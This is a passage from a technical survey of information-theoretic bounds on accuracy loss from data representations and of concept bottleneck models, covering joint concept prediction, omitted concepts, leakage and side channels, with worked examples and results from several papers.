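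A better inequality between accuracy loss and information loss cannot repair the bound. Rimanic and colleagues show this with two equally common inputs whose probabilities of disease are ½ − δ and ½ + δ. A representation that merges them loses exactly δ in accuracy, and about 2δ² nats of information when δ is small. With δ = 0.05, the true loss is 5 percentage points, and the bound exceeds it by less than a hundredth of a point. Any formula that uses only the information loss must cover this case, so it must also overstate the harm in cases like sign A.

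Because of the square root, the bound guarantees a small loss only when I(Y; X | Z) is much smaller. For a loss of at most one percentage point, I(Y; X | Z) must be at most 0.0002 nats. In the example, the two signs together carry 0.341 bits about the disease, so a representation would have to keep more than 99.9% of that information to get this guarantee.

### Other losses

Györfi and colleagues extend the bound to every loss function with a maximum value c:

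lowest expected loss from Z − lowest expected loss from X ≤ c·√(I(Y; X | Z)/2)

A transformation is *universally δ-lossless* for a class of losses if the left side is at most δ for every loss in the class. An information loss of at most 2δ²/c² guarantees this for all losses up to c. The result also covers representations with added noise. With the 3-to-1 costs from the previous section, using sign A alone raises the average loss by 0.05, while the bound is 0.58.

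Squared error has no maximum, so the proof needs another way to control large losses. Györfi and colleagues require that, for each value y of the label, the loss of a nearly optimal predictor fluctuates no more wildly than a normal variable with some variance σ²(y). The bound is then √(2·E[σ²(Y)]·I(Y; X | Z)). They work this out for a numerical label equal to a function of the input, with values between −K and K, plus independent noise N:

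excess squared error ≤ √((2E[N⁴] + 32K⁴) · I(Y; X | Z))

If K = 1 and the noise is standard normal, the right side is √(38·I). Ignoring the input adds at most 1 to the squared error, so the bound is informative only when the information loss I is below about 0.026 nats.

Because one number controls so many losses, Györfi and colleagues see this as a justification for the *information bottleneck*. This training method looks for a representation that contains as much information as possible about the label, subject to a limit on how much it contains about the input. Among representations within that limit, it picks the one with the smallest bound for all bounded losses at once.

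Györfi and colleagues also consider a sequence of transformations T₁, T₂, … that reproduce the input more and more closely, for example by rounding it less and less. If the distance between Tₙ(X) and X shrinks to zero in probability, the excess loss shrinks to zero for every bounded loss. They state this result assuming only that the distribution of Tₙ(X) approaches that of X, which is not enough. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, the label is whether X exceeds one half, and every Tₙ doubles X and drops the whole-number part. Then Tₙ(X) has the same distribution as X but is independent of the label, so the error is 50% for every n.

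### Replacing mutual information with other divergences

Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, look for tighter bounds by changing how they measure the remaining link between X and Y. For each value of Z, mutual information compares the actual joint distribution of input and label, P, with the distribution Q that would hold if the two were independent. It does so with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two of the alternatives, each with an adjustable number α between 0 and 1, give the following bounds for a loss of at most c:

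- *Rényi divergence*, D_α = ln(Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α − 1), here between the inputs' distribution given both label and Z and their distribution given Z alone: the bound is c·√(D_α/(2α)).
- *α-Jensen–Shannon divergence*, JS_α = α·D(P ‖ M) + (1 − α)·D(Q ‖ M), where M is the mixture αP + (1 − α)Q: the bound is c·√(JS_α/(2α(1 − α))).

The Rényi bound becomes the mutual information bound as α approaches 1, and the Jensen–Shannon bound becomes the same bound as α approaches 0. Every α gives a valid bound, so one can use the smallest bound.

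Omanwar and colleagues compare these bounds on a label with q possible values. The input X is a copy of the label that takes a random wrong value 15% of the time, and Z is a copy of X that takes a random wrong value 5% of the time. Under zero-one loss, the Jensen–Shannon bound is tightest over a wide range of α. As q increases from 2 to 200, it improves on the mutual information bound by a larger amount and over a wider range of α. In two examples with normally distributed noise and a loss with no fixed maximum, the Jensen–Shannon bound is tighter than the mutual information bound for α below about 0.3 in one and about 0.7 in the other. A third bound, based on Sibson's version of mutual information, gives no improvement under zero-one loss.

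On the four x-rays, the Jensen–Shannon bound with α = ½ is 20.1 points for sign A and 32.1 for sign B, slightly worse than before. No choice of divergence can bring the bound for A down to the true loss of zero, because all of these divergences are positive whenever Z changes the posterior, even if no decision changes.

### Safe transformations

Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation *δ-safe* if it raises the Bayes error by at most δ. They wanted to explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers work better on some transformed inputs than on others, but the definition applies to any representation. Sign A is 0-safe and sign B is 0.125-safe.

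They also give a bound that starts from an actual head. Let g(Z) be the probability of disease that the head reports, and let S be its mean squared distance from the true posterior:

S = E[(g(Z) − η(X))²]

They prove that the transformation is 2√S-safe, but the factor of two is unnecessary. P(Y = 1 | Z) is the function of Z closest to η(X) in mean square, so its mean distance from η(X) is at most √S. The excess Bayes error is at most that mean distance, so it is also at most √S.

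Nobody can compute S from data, because nobody observes η(X). But one can measure the head's squared error against the labels, which splits into two parts:

E[(g(Z) − Y)²] = S + E[(η(X) − Y)²]

The last term is the same for every representation, so we can use the measured error to tell which of two representations has the smaller S, but not how large either S is. Rimanic and colleagues used this to compare 30 transformations on six datasets. On images, the measured squared error correlated strongly with the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The correlation was weaker on text, but improved when they also accounted for the size of the head's weights.

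Safety for one population carries over to a similar one, though the guarantee is weak. If the divergence D between the old and new joint distributions of input and label is at most ε²/8 nats, a transformation that is δ-safe for the old population is (δ + ε)-safe for the new one. For the second hospital in the previous section, the divergence is 0.058 nats, so the theorem guarantees only that sign A loses at most 68 percentage points of accuracy there, while the actual loss is about 6.

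### Testing whether a representation is lossless

One can also test whether the data are consistent with no loss at all, rather than bound the loss. Györfi and colleagues test whether a transformation is lossless for every loss function, which means that X and Y are independent given Z.

The test scales the input, the label and the representation to lie between 0 and 1, and cuts their ranges into cubic cells of side h. For each combination of an input cell a, a label cell b and a representation cell c, it compares the share of examples that fall there with the share that independence would predict:

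L = Σ | share(a, b, c) − share(a, c) · share(b, c) / share(c) |

If L reaches a threshold that shrinks as the sample grows, the test rejects the claim that the transformation is lossless.

With unlimited data on the four x-rays, L would be 0.30 for sign A and 0.55 for sign B, twice the mean distances between posteriors in the table above. In general, L estimates twice that distance once the cells are fine enough. The test therefore rejects A, even though A loses no accuracy. Györfi and Walk test for lost accuracy alone, by estimating B(Z) − B(X) from nearest neighbours. Their test applies to representations that keep some of the input's variables and drop the rest.

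Györfi and colleagues prove that their test is *strongly consistent*, meaning that with probability one it makes only finitely many mistakes as the sample grows, whether or not the transformation is lossless. The sample size after which the test is always right is random, though, and a user with 10,000 x-rays can't tell from the theorem whether they have reached it. Györfi and colleagues cite a result of Shah and Peters that explains part of the difficulty. If a test limits its false rejections at every sample size, its ability to detect real losses can improve arbitrarily slowly.

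The proof also assumes that the distribution of inputs given Z changes smoothly with Z. Yes-or-no concepts satisfy this assumption because small enough cells never contain two different values. Continuous concept scores computed from the input violate it because different scores always come from separate sets of inputs, however close the scores are. Whether a strongly consistent test exists without any such condition is an open problem.

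High-dimensional inputs cause the most trouble in practice. The largest part of the threshold is at least 1.18·√(M/n), where M is the number of cell combinations and n the number of examples, and L is at most 2. Once M exceeds about 3n, the threshold is above 2, so the test accepts every representation as lossless, even one that keeps no information about the input. Even the images of a hundred black-or-white pixels mentioned earlier would need about 10^30 input cells. For the theorem to apply, n must grow faster than (1/h)^(d + d′ + 1), where d is the number of variables in the input and d′ the number in the representation.

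Estimating I(Y; X | Z), the difference between the lowest log losses from Z and from X, runs into the same problem. For a few yes-or-no concepts, counting examples gives the lowest log loss from Z. The lowest log loss from X requires the posterior for whole images, and a trained network only gives a log loss at or above it. Subtracting the network's log loss instead can underestimate the information loss, so a bound computed from the result may overstate the accuracy the representation allows.

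Audibert and Tsybakov bound how far the error of a classifier based on an estimated posterior can exceed the Bayes error in the worst case. If the posterior changes at a limited rate as the input changes, this excess is at most of order n^(−1/(2+d)) after n examples, where d is the number of input dimensions, and no method can improve on that rate without further assumptions. Halving this bound takes 8 times as much data when the input is a single number, about 4,000 times as much with ten numbers, and about 5 × 10^30 times as much with a hundred. Real images may be much easier than the worst case, but proving a better guarantee for them requires an assumption about how the images arise.

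## Concepts that can only be guessed from the input

Concept bottleneck models assume that their list of concepts is *complete*, meaning that the input adds nothing about the label once one knows the true concept values C:

I(Y; X | C) = 0

But unlike a representation Z, which the model computes from the input, C is a fact about the patient or the bird that the input may not reveal. When it doesn't, the model can pass only guesses about C to the head, and these may not be enough to match the best possible accuracy, even if the list of concepts is complete.

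Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found this difference in photographs of birds. As they added groups of concepts, a head given the true values kept improving even after the list was complete. They explain this with concepts such as belly colour, which can identify the species but may not be visible in the photograph. The error rate from true concepts can therefore be lower than B(X), so high accuracy from true concepts does not show what a model can achieve from photographs.

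### Adding up over the possible concepts

Suppose there are k yes-or-no concepts, and let c stand for one combination of their values. The probability of a label is an average over the combinations:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | c, x)

If the list is complete, x makes no difference in the last factor, so

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | c)

The joint distribution of the concepts, P(c | x) for every c, is therefore sufficient for predicting the label. The k binary concepts have 2^k combinations, whose probabilities add up to one, so specifying the distribution takes up to 2^k − 1 separate numbers. That is 3 numbers for two concepts, 1,023 for ten, and about 5 × 10^33 for the 112 bird concepts that Koh and colleagues used.

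A shorter summary may be enough for one particular label. In the extreme case, the summary is the label's posterior, which explains nothing. But a representation Z that has to work for every label for which the concepts are complete must determine the concepts' whole joint distribution, even if only accuracy matters. Suppose two inputs share a value of Z, but some combination of concept values has probability 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Suppose also that a label is 1 with probability 1 under that combination and 0.25 under any other. The label is then 1 with probability 0.475 for the first input and 0.55 for the second, so the best prediction is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. We can construct a similar label for any other difference in the joint distribution.

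Most models pass on much less. In *soft* prediction, the head receives a separate probability for each of the k concepts, P(C_j = 1 | x). In *hard* prediction, it receives only definite values. Some hard models round each probability to 0 or 1. Others, like those of Havasi and colleagues, draw many combinations of concept values at random and average the head's predictions over them. A *joint* prediction keeps the probabilities of whole combinations.

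### Two shirts in a black-and-white photograph

Two football players each wear a red or a blue shirt, and the concepts are "the left player wears red" and "the right player wears red". The label is 1 if the players are opponents, which makes it the *exclusive-or* of the concepts: it is 1 when exactly one of them is true. In one black-and-white photograph the shirts have the same shade of grey, and in another they have different shades. The lighting varies so much that nobody can tell whether a given shade is red or blue.

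| Photograph | Both red | Only left red | Only right red | Both blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same shade | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| different shades | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Anyone looking at the photographs can tell team-mates from opponents without error. But each player wears red with probability 1/2 in both photographs, so a soft representation is (1/2, 1/2) for both, and its head must make the same prediction for each. If the photographs are equally common, the lowest possible error rises from 0 to 50%, even though the concept list is complete and every separate probability is exactly right. Hard predictions based on the same two numbers do no better.

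Scoring the concepts one at a time does not reveal this failure. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) shows that each concept's separate probability is enough to get as many individual concepts right as possible, even when the concepts are not independent. Getting the whole list right requires choosing the most probable combination, and even that combination may still give the wrong label. For example, if "both red" has probability 0.4 and the two mixed combinations have probability 0.3 each, the most probable combination makes the players team-mates, but they are opponents with probability 0.6.

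van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, ran an experiment with the same structure. They showed networks pairs of handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and told them only whether the digits differed. The images are clear, but nothing in the training data shows which shape is the 1, so a well-calibrated model should have the uncertainty in the table. Models that predicted the two digits independently learned the label in all 20 runs, but only by settling on one reading of the shapes, and in 11 runs it was the wrong one. The researchers then trained the models to spread probability evenly over the combinations that fit the label. The independent model's label accuracy fell to 51%, while a model with one output per combination reached 99.7%.

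### A concept with three values

A single concept can cause the same problem if the model outputs only its average. As with the severity grades earlier, an average of 1 can mean a certain 1 or an even chance of 0 and 2. Suppose the concept is a patient's temperature, with 0 for low, 1 for normal and 2 for high, and the label is 1 only when the temperature is normal. The input is a nurse's note that reads either "temperature normal" or "temperature abnormal", and low and high are equally likely when it reads "abnormal". The average is then 1 for both notes, so if the notes are equally common, the best head is wrong half the time, even though the note determines the label.

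Reporting the most probable value separates these two notes but fails on others. For a vaguer note, the probabilities of low, normal and high might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The most probable value is normal, as for the first note, but the temperature is abnormal with probability 0.6. With only one concept, reporting the probability of each value solves this, because these probabilities are the joint distribution.

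### When separate probabilities are enough

If the input determines the concepts, only one combination of concepts has positive probability, and the sum reduces to P(y | x) = P(y | c). Each concept's probability is then 0 or 1, so even hard predictions are sufficient for the label. Taeb and colleagues ensure this by assuming that images are generated without noise.

Separate probabilities are also enough if the concepts are independent given the input:

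P(c | x) = P(c_1 | x) · P(c_2 | x) · … · P(c_k | x)

The k numbers then determine the probability of every combination. The previous condition is a special case of this one, because a concept whose value is certain is independent of all the others. This condition also holds whenever only one concept is uncertain.

Independence given the input is different from independence in the population. Yellow crowns and yellow breasts often occur together in birds, but a clear photograph shows whether a bird has each, so no dependence remains given the photograph. If a coin toss decided each player's shirt color, the colors would be independent in the population but still dependent given the black-and-white photograph.

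Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, assume both completeness and independence given the input. They consider these assumptions mild, and for a clear picture of a traffic sign, whose colour, shape and symbol are all visible, they are. Under them, the mean total variation distance between the model's label probabilities and the true ones is at most

ε_1 + … + ε_k + 2ε_head

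Here ε_j is the mean distance between the predicted and true probabilities of concept j, and ε_head is the distance between the learned and true joint distributions of concepts and label. Reducing any of these errors tightens the bound. In the shirt example, they can all be zero while the label probabilities are off by 1/2, so the bound depends on independence.

When the concepts are only weakly dependent, multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were independent changes the label probabilities only slightly. The change is at most the total variation distance between that product and the true joint distribution. In the shirt example, that distance is 1/2, and the label probabilities change by exactly that much.

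Even strong dependence is harmless if each concept adds a fixed amount to the probability of the label:

P(Y = 1 | c) = a + b_1c_1 + … + b_kc_k

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so P(Y = 1 | x) has the same form, with the probability of each concept in place of its value.

### What the head has to compute

In this additive case, a linear head that receives separate probabilities is exactly right. In general it is not, even if the concepts are independent and a linear rule works perfectly on their true values. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when two signs are both present. On true values, the rule "predict disease if c_1 + c_2 exceeds 1.5" is always right. If the signs are independent given the x-ray, the probability of disease is the product of their probabilities, p_1p_2. Consider three x-rays:

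| p_1 | p_2 | Probability of disease | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | no disease |
| 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 | no disease |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.55 | disease |

The last pair of probabilities lies halfway between the other two. A linear head therefore gives the last x-ray the average of the other two scores, so the head cannot place that x-ray above a threshold and both of the others below it.

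The remedy is to apply the head to each combination c of definite concept values and average its predictions, weighting each by P(c | x). The head can stay linear because its inputs are only zeros and ones. With 112 concepts, the full sum has too many terms to compute, so models either average over random draws of c or use a head whose structure makes the sum manageable.

Chen and colleagues compute the sum with a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that represents the joint distribution of concepts and label. In one test, they formed 127 classes of faces by pairing common combinations of eight facial concepts with rare ones, so a class could contain two quite different kinds of face. A concept model with a linear head classified 16.6% of faces correctly, compared with 33.7% for the circuit model and 37.0% for an unrestricted network. The head may not explain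 the whole gap between the linear and circuit models, because the circuit model also groups related concepts into attributes such as "hair". With a linear head, that grouping alone raised concept accuracy from 33% to 45%.

### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi and colleagues proposed an early remedy for dependence. Their model predicts the first concept from the input, the second from the input and the first, and so on:

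P(c | x) = P(c_1 | x) · P(c_2 | x, c_1) · … · P(c_k | x, c_1, …, c_{k−1})

Any joint distribution can be written in this form, so in principle such an *autoregressive* model can represent any of them exactly. For the shirts, it would give the left player red with probability 1/2, then give the right player the same or the opposite colour. To predict a label, it draws 200 combinations and averages the head's predictions over them.

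Havasi and colleagues tested the model on two tasks with complete concept lists. On the birds, it raised label accuracy from 79.5% for an independent hard model to 81.7%. The share of photographs with all 112 concepts right rose much more, from 68.0% to 81.4%. The other task was to predict a hospital warning score, which grades how abnormal a patient's vital signs are, through 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Label accuracy rose from 46.6% to 48.5%. A soft model had slightly higher label accuracy on the birds, 82.7%, but it got all 112 concepts right for only 47.9% of the photographs. They attribute its label accuracy to *leakage*, meaning that its concept scores contained information that the true concept values do not.

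Much of the dependence comes from how the birds were labelled. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values, set by majority vote. If a photograph could show either of two species, there are only two possible sets of concept values, and drawing each concept independently mixes them into combinations that neither species has. The separate probabilities may still contain enough information, because wherever the two sets differ, the probability of a concept equals the probability of one of the species, and a suitable head can often predict the species from that.

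### A normal distribution over the concepts

Drawing concepts in sequence is slow. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) predicts them together through their *logits*. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), which can be any number. For each image, a network outputs the means and covariances of a multivariate normal distribution over the logits. The model draws a set of logits, turns them into probabilities, draws a 0 or 1 for each concept, and averages the head's predictions over many draws. In the photograph with matching shades, if the logits for the two players' colours had large variances and a strong positive correlation, nearly every draw would give both players the same colour.

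For 112 concepts, this takes 112 means and 6,328 variances and covariances, far fewer numbers than the full joint distribution needs. But a normal distribution can represent dependence only between pairs. Suppose an input reveals only that an odd number of three concepts are true, with all such combinations equally likely. Any two of the concepts are then independent. A normal distribution that matches the distribution of every pair must make all three independent, so it assigns probability 1/2 to an odd number being true and 1/2 to an even number.

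In experiments by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, the stochastic model classified 69.9% of the birds correctly, against 69.2% for an autoregressive model that took about 15 times as long to evaluate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the stochastic model classified 71.7% correctly and the autoregressive model 68.9%.

### Mixtures of concept profiles

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, represents dependence with K hidden classes, each a typical profile of concepts such as "black wings and a black body". The network predicts the probability π_k(x) of each class and, within each class, the probability of each concept:

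P(c | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) · P(c_1 | x, class k) · … · P(c_k′ | x, class k)

where k′ is the number of concepts. The concepts are independent within a class but dependent once one averages over classes. Four classes, one for each combination, would be enough for the two shirts. With enough classes the model can represent any joint distribution, including the odd-number example.

Park compared the designs with the same image networks. The accuracies, in per cent, include CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and 892 concepts:

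| Concept predictions | Birds | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 67.5 | 69.6 | 39.3 |
| hard, independent | 67.3 | 68.8 | 38.0 |
| stochastic, better of two versions | 69.9 | 70.9 | 39.8 |
| latent class | 72.4 | 71.5 | 40.0 |

The latent class model clearly outperforms the stochastic model on the bird data, but on CIFAR-100 its lead is within the variation between runs. The bird data suit the latent class model especially well because each of the 200 species has one fixed profile, so the data are exactly a mixture of 200 profiles.

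A cleaner test of dependence between concepts changes only the number of classes in the model. With one class, the concepts are independent. Going from one class to 200 raised label accuracy from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.8% to 40.2% on CIFAR-100. The average accuracy of individual concepts rose by only about 0.3 percentage points on each dataset, so the benefit came mostly from modeling which concepts occur together.

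On both CIFAR datasets, a model that matches images with text assigned the concept labels from the photographs, so the photographs determine the labels. The uncertainty behind these gains lies in the network, which has not learned to recognise every concept. The sum over combinations still applies, with the network's features in place of x, because a list that is complete for the image is also complete for any features the network computes from the image.

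A better network might therefore reduce the need for a joint prediction, but the evidence is mixed. In a separate experiment with a stronger image encoder, the latent class model's lead over the independent hard model shrank from 2.7 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 but grew from 2.0 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-100.

A joint prediction also makes human corrections more useful. If someone tells the model that the left player wears red in the photograph with different shades, it can infer that the right player wears blue. The latent class model does this by using Bayes' rule to raise the weight of classes that fit the correction. After five corrections per photograph, it identified 96.9% of the birds, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the independent hard one.

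### Testing the joint models for leakage

A richer description of the concepts could give a network more room to encode the label. Hard values seem to reduce this problem but do not rule it out, because training for label accuracy can push the network towards whichever combinations of values produce the right label. In *CBM-Bench* (2026), Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues compare concept models on measures beyond accuracy and find that soft representations leak more than hard ones, though hard models are often less accurate.

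Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining each model. The shuffled labels keep their correlations with one another but carry no information about the image, so a model that relies on their meaning should perform at chance. The latent class and independent hard models stayed at or near chance. The stochastic model reached 5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, whose head takes continuous concept scores as input, remained almost as accurate as with the true labels.

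In another test, Park replaced each model's concept predictions with the true values. Accuracy rose for the latent class, stochastic and independent hard models, and fell sharply for the label-free model. A rise does not rule out a small leak, because the gain from correct concepts can outweigh the loss of leaked information. The shuffling test is more sensitive to such a leak, but it uses a retrained model, which may not use its concepts as the original did.

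## Concept lists that leave something out

A model can know every concept on its list perfectly and still fall short if the list is missing something. A radiologist who names ten variables for arthritis may leave out an eleventh that the x-ray shows and the diagnosis depends on. The list is then incomplete:

I(Y; X | C) > 0

Leaving a concept off the list doesn't always lower accuracy. In the four-x-ray example, a list with only sign A still allows the best possible error rate, 22.5%, but with only sign B the lowest achievable error rate is 35%. The general information bound gives an upper limit on the loss in accuracy, but that limit is usually loose. Finding the actual loss requires stronger assumptions about how the concepts and the label are related.

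### A model in which the loss can be calculated

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, assume that all the concepts, listed and omitted, follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. Write C for the listed concepts and U for the omitted ones. A hidden score T is a weighted sum of both, plus independent normal noise N:

T = aᵀC + bᵀU + N

The label is 1 when T is positive and 0 otherwise. T could be the severity of a disease that doctors diagnose above some threshold.

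Someone who knows C also knows something about U if the two are correlated. The best prediction of T from C is again a weighted sum:

M = φᵀC, with φ = a + Σ_C⁻¹ Σ_CU b

Here Σ_C is the covariance matrix of the listed concepts, and Σ_CU holds their covariances with the omitted ones. The remaining part, D = T − M, is independent of C and equally likely to be positive or negative. The best guess is therefore 1 when M is positive and 0 when M is negative, which a linear head can produce.

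This guess is right when M and T have the same sign. To find how often that happens, divide M and D by their standard deviations, σ_M and σ_D, and plot them as a point in the plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. M changes sign along one line through the origin and T along another, and the angle θ between the lines satisfies

cos θ = σ_M / √(σ_M² + σ_D²) = ρ

where ρ is the correlation between T and M. The guess is wrong when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which has probability θ/π. The accuracy is therefore

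1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Parisini and colleagues state the theorem in the equivalent form 1/2 + arctan(σ_M/σ_D)/π. If the listed concepts explain half the variance of T, then ρ = √(1/2), arcsin(ρ) = π/4, and the accuracy is 75%. Explaining 90% of the variance gives about 90% accuracy, but reaching 99% accuracy requires explaining 99.9% of the variance.

The theorem also separates the contributions of listed and omitted concepts:

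σ_M² = aᵀΣ_C a + 2aᵀΣ_CU b + bᵀΣ_UC Σ_C⁻¹ Σ_CU b

σ_D² = bᵀV b + σ²

where Σ_UC is the transpose of Σ_CU, V is the covariance of the omitted concepts once C is known, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term of σ_M² is the signal from the listed concepts alone. The second is positive if the omitted signal tends to reinforce the listed one and negative if it tends to cancel it. The third is the part of the omitted signal that one can recover from the listed concepts. The term bᵀVb is the part that one cannot recover.

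Take one listed and one omitted concept, each with variance 1 and weight 1, and no noise. Only their correlation varies:

| Correlation | Listed signal | Reinforcing or cancelling | Recoverable | Unrecoverable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 83.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 75.0% |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 66.7% |

Knowing both concepts would give 100% accuracy in every row. When the correlation is negative, a high value of the listed concept tends to come with a low value of the omitted one, so the listed concept is less useful for predicting their sum.

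In this model, omitting a signal that the list cannot recover always lowers accuracy. Because T varies continuously, some inputs are close enough to the threshold for the missing part to change the best prediction. None of the four x-rays is that close, so a list with only A loses no accuracy there. The formula also applies only when the threshold is at the mean of T, which makes both labels equally common. If a disease is rare, always predicting its absence is already more than 50% accurate.

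Parisini and colleagues focus mainly on what they call frustration, where an omitted concept's correlations with two listed concepts clash with the correlation between those two. In news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment are inversely correlated, yet both rise with the sentiment's intensity. They simulated 600 datasets with 50 concepts, of which 10 to 40 were listed. Concept models were less accurate under frustration, while an unrestricted network was equally accurate with or without it.

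The theorem does not fully explain this drop. The second term of σ_M² can help or hurt, depending on the weights as well as the correlations. The simulations drew the weights at random around zero, so the term should roughly average out. The trained models also predicted the listed concepts less accurately under frustration, which the theorem does not cover because it assumes that the concepts' true values are known.

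### How leakage makes up the loss

A trained concept model can do better than its list allows. Suppose the list contains only sign B, and the model gives these scores for it:

| Sign A | Sign B | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.99 |
| absent | present | 0.90 |
| present | absent | 0.10 |
| absent | absent | 0.01 |

Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so the model's concept accuracy is perfect. But the four scores also identify the four kinds of x-ray, so a small network used as the head can infer sign A from them and lower the error rate from 35% to 22.5%. A doctor who sees "sign B: 0.90" cannot tell that the score also encodes the absence of sign A.

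This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. Write Ĉ_i for the model's representation of concept i and C_i for its true value. *Task leakage* means that the representation tells more about the label than the true value does:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

*Inter-concept leakage* means that it tells more about another concept j than the true value does:

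I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

In the example, the true value of B carries 0.07 bits of information about the disease, and the score carries 0.34 bits. Joint training favors such scores because they lower the label loss, while scores of 0.90 and 0.99 give nearly the same concept loss.

Alshami and colleagues measure task leakage by dividing each concept's excess information by the entropy of the label, then averaging over concepts. They count negative differences as zero. The example scores 0.28. In their comparison of existing models, training for higher concept accuracy could reduce leakage.

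A low leakage score does not prove that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept by a vector of numbers instead of a single score. An energy-based model scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The measure is also computed for one concept at a time. If two scores each contain one hidden bit, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two bits, neither score alone contains any information about the label, so the measured leakage is zero.

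### Side channels

Some designers supply the missing information through a *side channel*, which passes extra, unnamed features from the input to the head alongside the concepts. The head computes g(ĉ, z), where z could be a few hundred numbers from a neural network. With a large enough side channel, the model can be as accurate as an unrestricted network, regardless of which concepts are on the list.

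Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by running it in two modes. The default mode uses z. The *bottleneck mode* replaces z with values drawn independently of the input, for example from the side channel's average distribution over the training data. The *sidechannel independence score* is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same prediction. With 1,000 test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points around the measured share at 95% confidence. Debot and Marra give a margin of 2 points in their example, which is too narrow. They also propose adding a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between the modes.

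A model may need its side channel even if the concept list is complete. A linear head cannot compute the exclusive-or of two concepts, c₁ and c₂. But if the side channel supplies their product, the head can compute it as

c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂

The side channel adds no information here, because the product can be computed from the concepts. It only makes up for the head's limited flexibility. An accuracy gain from a side channel therefore doesn't by itself show that concepts are missing. One would also have to try a more flexible head on the concepts alone.

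### A penalty that creates a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the ordinary design does not restrict information. Training rewards each component of the representation for predicting its concept, but nothing discourages it from holding other information, so one component could in principle encode the whole image.

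Experiments tested this by leaving out concepts on purpose. In one dataset, MPI3D, the label was an object's shape, and the listed concepts gave little information about it. Hard models, which pass only definite concept values to the head, got 24% right. An ordinary concept model got 99.9% right, almost the same as an unrestricted network. The concepts could not have supplied that accuracy, so the ordinary model's concept scores must have carried other information.

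The remedy is a *minimal concept bottleneck model*, trained to make each component Z_j depend on the input only through its own concept. The training loss includes a penalty on

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

In practice, for a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the network's output and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Encoding information beyond the concept moves the output away from its target, which increases the penalty. The model also adds random noise to each component, which blurs small differences.

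The penalty worked as intended on artificial images, and it lowered accuracy as one would expect. The table gives label accuracy in per cent:

| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| unrestricted network | 100.0 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| ordinary concept model | 99.9 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| minimal, weak penalty | 92.7 | 72.4 | 78.3 |
| minimal, medium penalty | 46.0 | 70.8 | 77.4 |
| minimal, strong penalty | 24.9 | 70.5 | 73.5 |

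Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much information the representation contains about the omitted factors beyond what the listed concepts provide. On MPI3D, the ordinary model removed 28% of the uncertainty about an omitted factor that affects the label, and the strong penalty reduced this to zero. On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty reduced it only from 18.5% to 17.6%. They attribute such failures to highly varied data and the limits of the network.

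Uncertainty about the concepts may be another reason. If a concept is present with probability p given the image, the output that minimises the penalty is 3(2p − 1). The component's output then encodes this probability rather than the concept's true value, and the degree of uncertainty can provide extra information about the image. Concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 85%, so there was substantial uncertainty.

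The comparison with other designs needs some care because it measured the representation before the hard models turn it into definite values. Those models look leaky by this measure, but their heads never receive most of the extra information. Their 24% accuracy on MPI3D confirms this.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but argues against trying to eliminate it. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot recover the lost accuracy, and he doubts that people will accept an inaccurate model because it is easier to interpret. He therefore asks what kind of leakage leaves a model correctable.

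His answer is *benign leakage*. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part C̄_i that a human correction changes and a residual R_i that it leaves alone. Write R for all the residuals together, C₋ᵢ for the other true concepts, and Ĉ₋ᵢ for their representations. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals hold everything the input says about the label that the true concepts do not.
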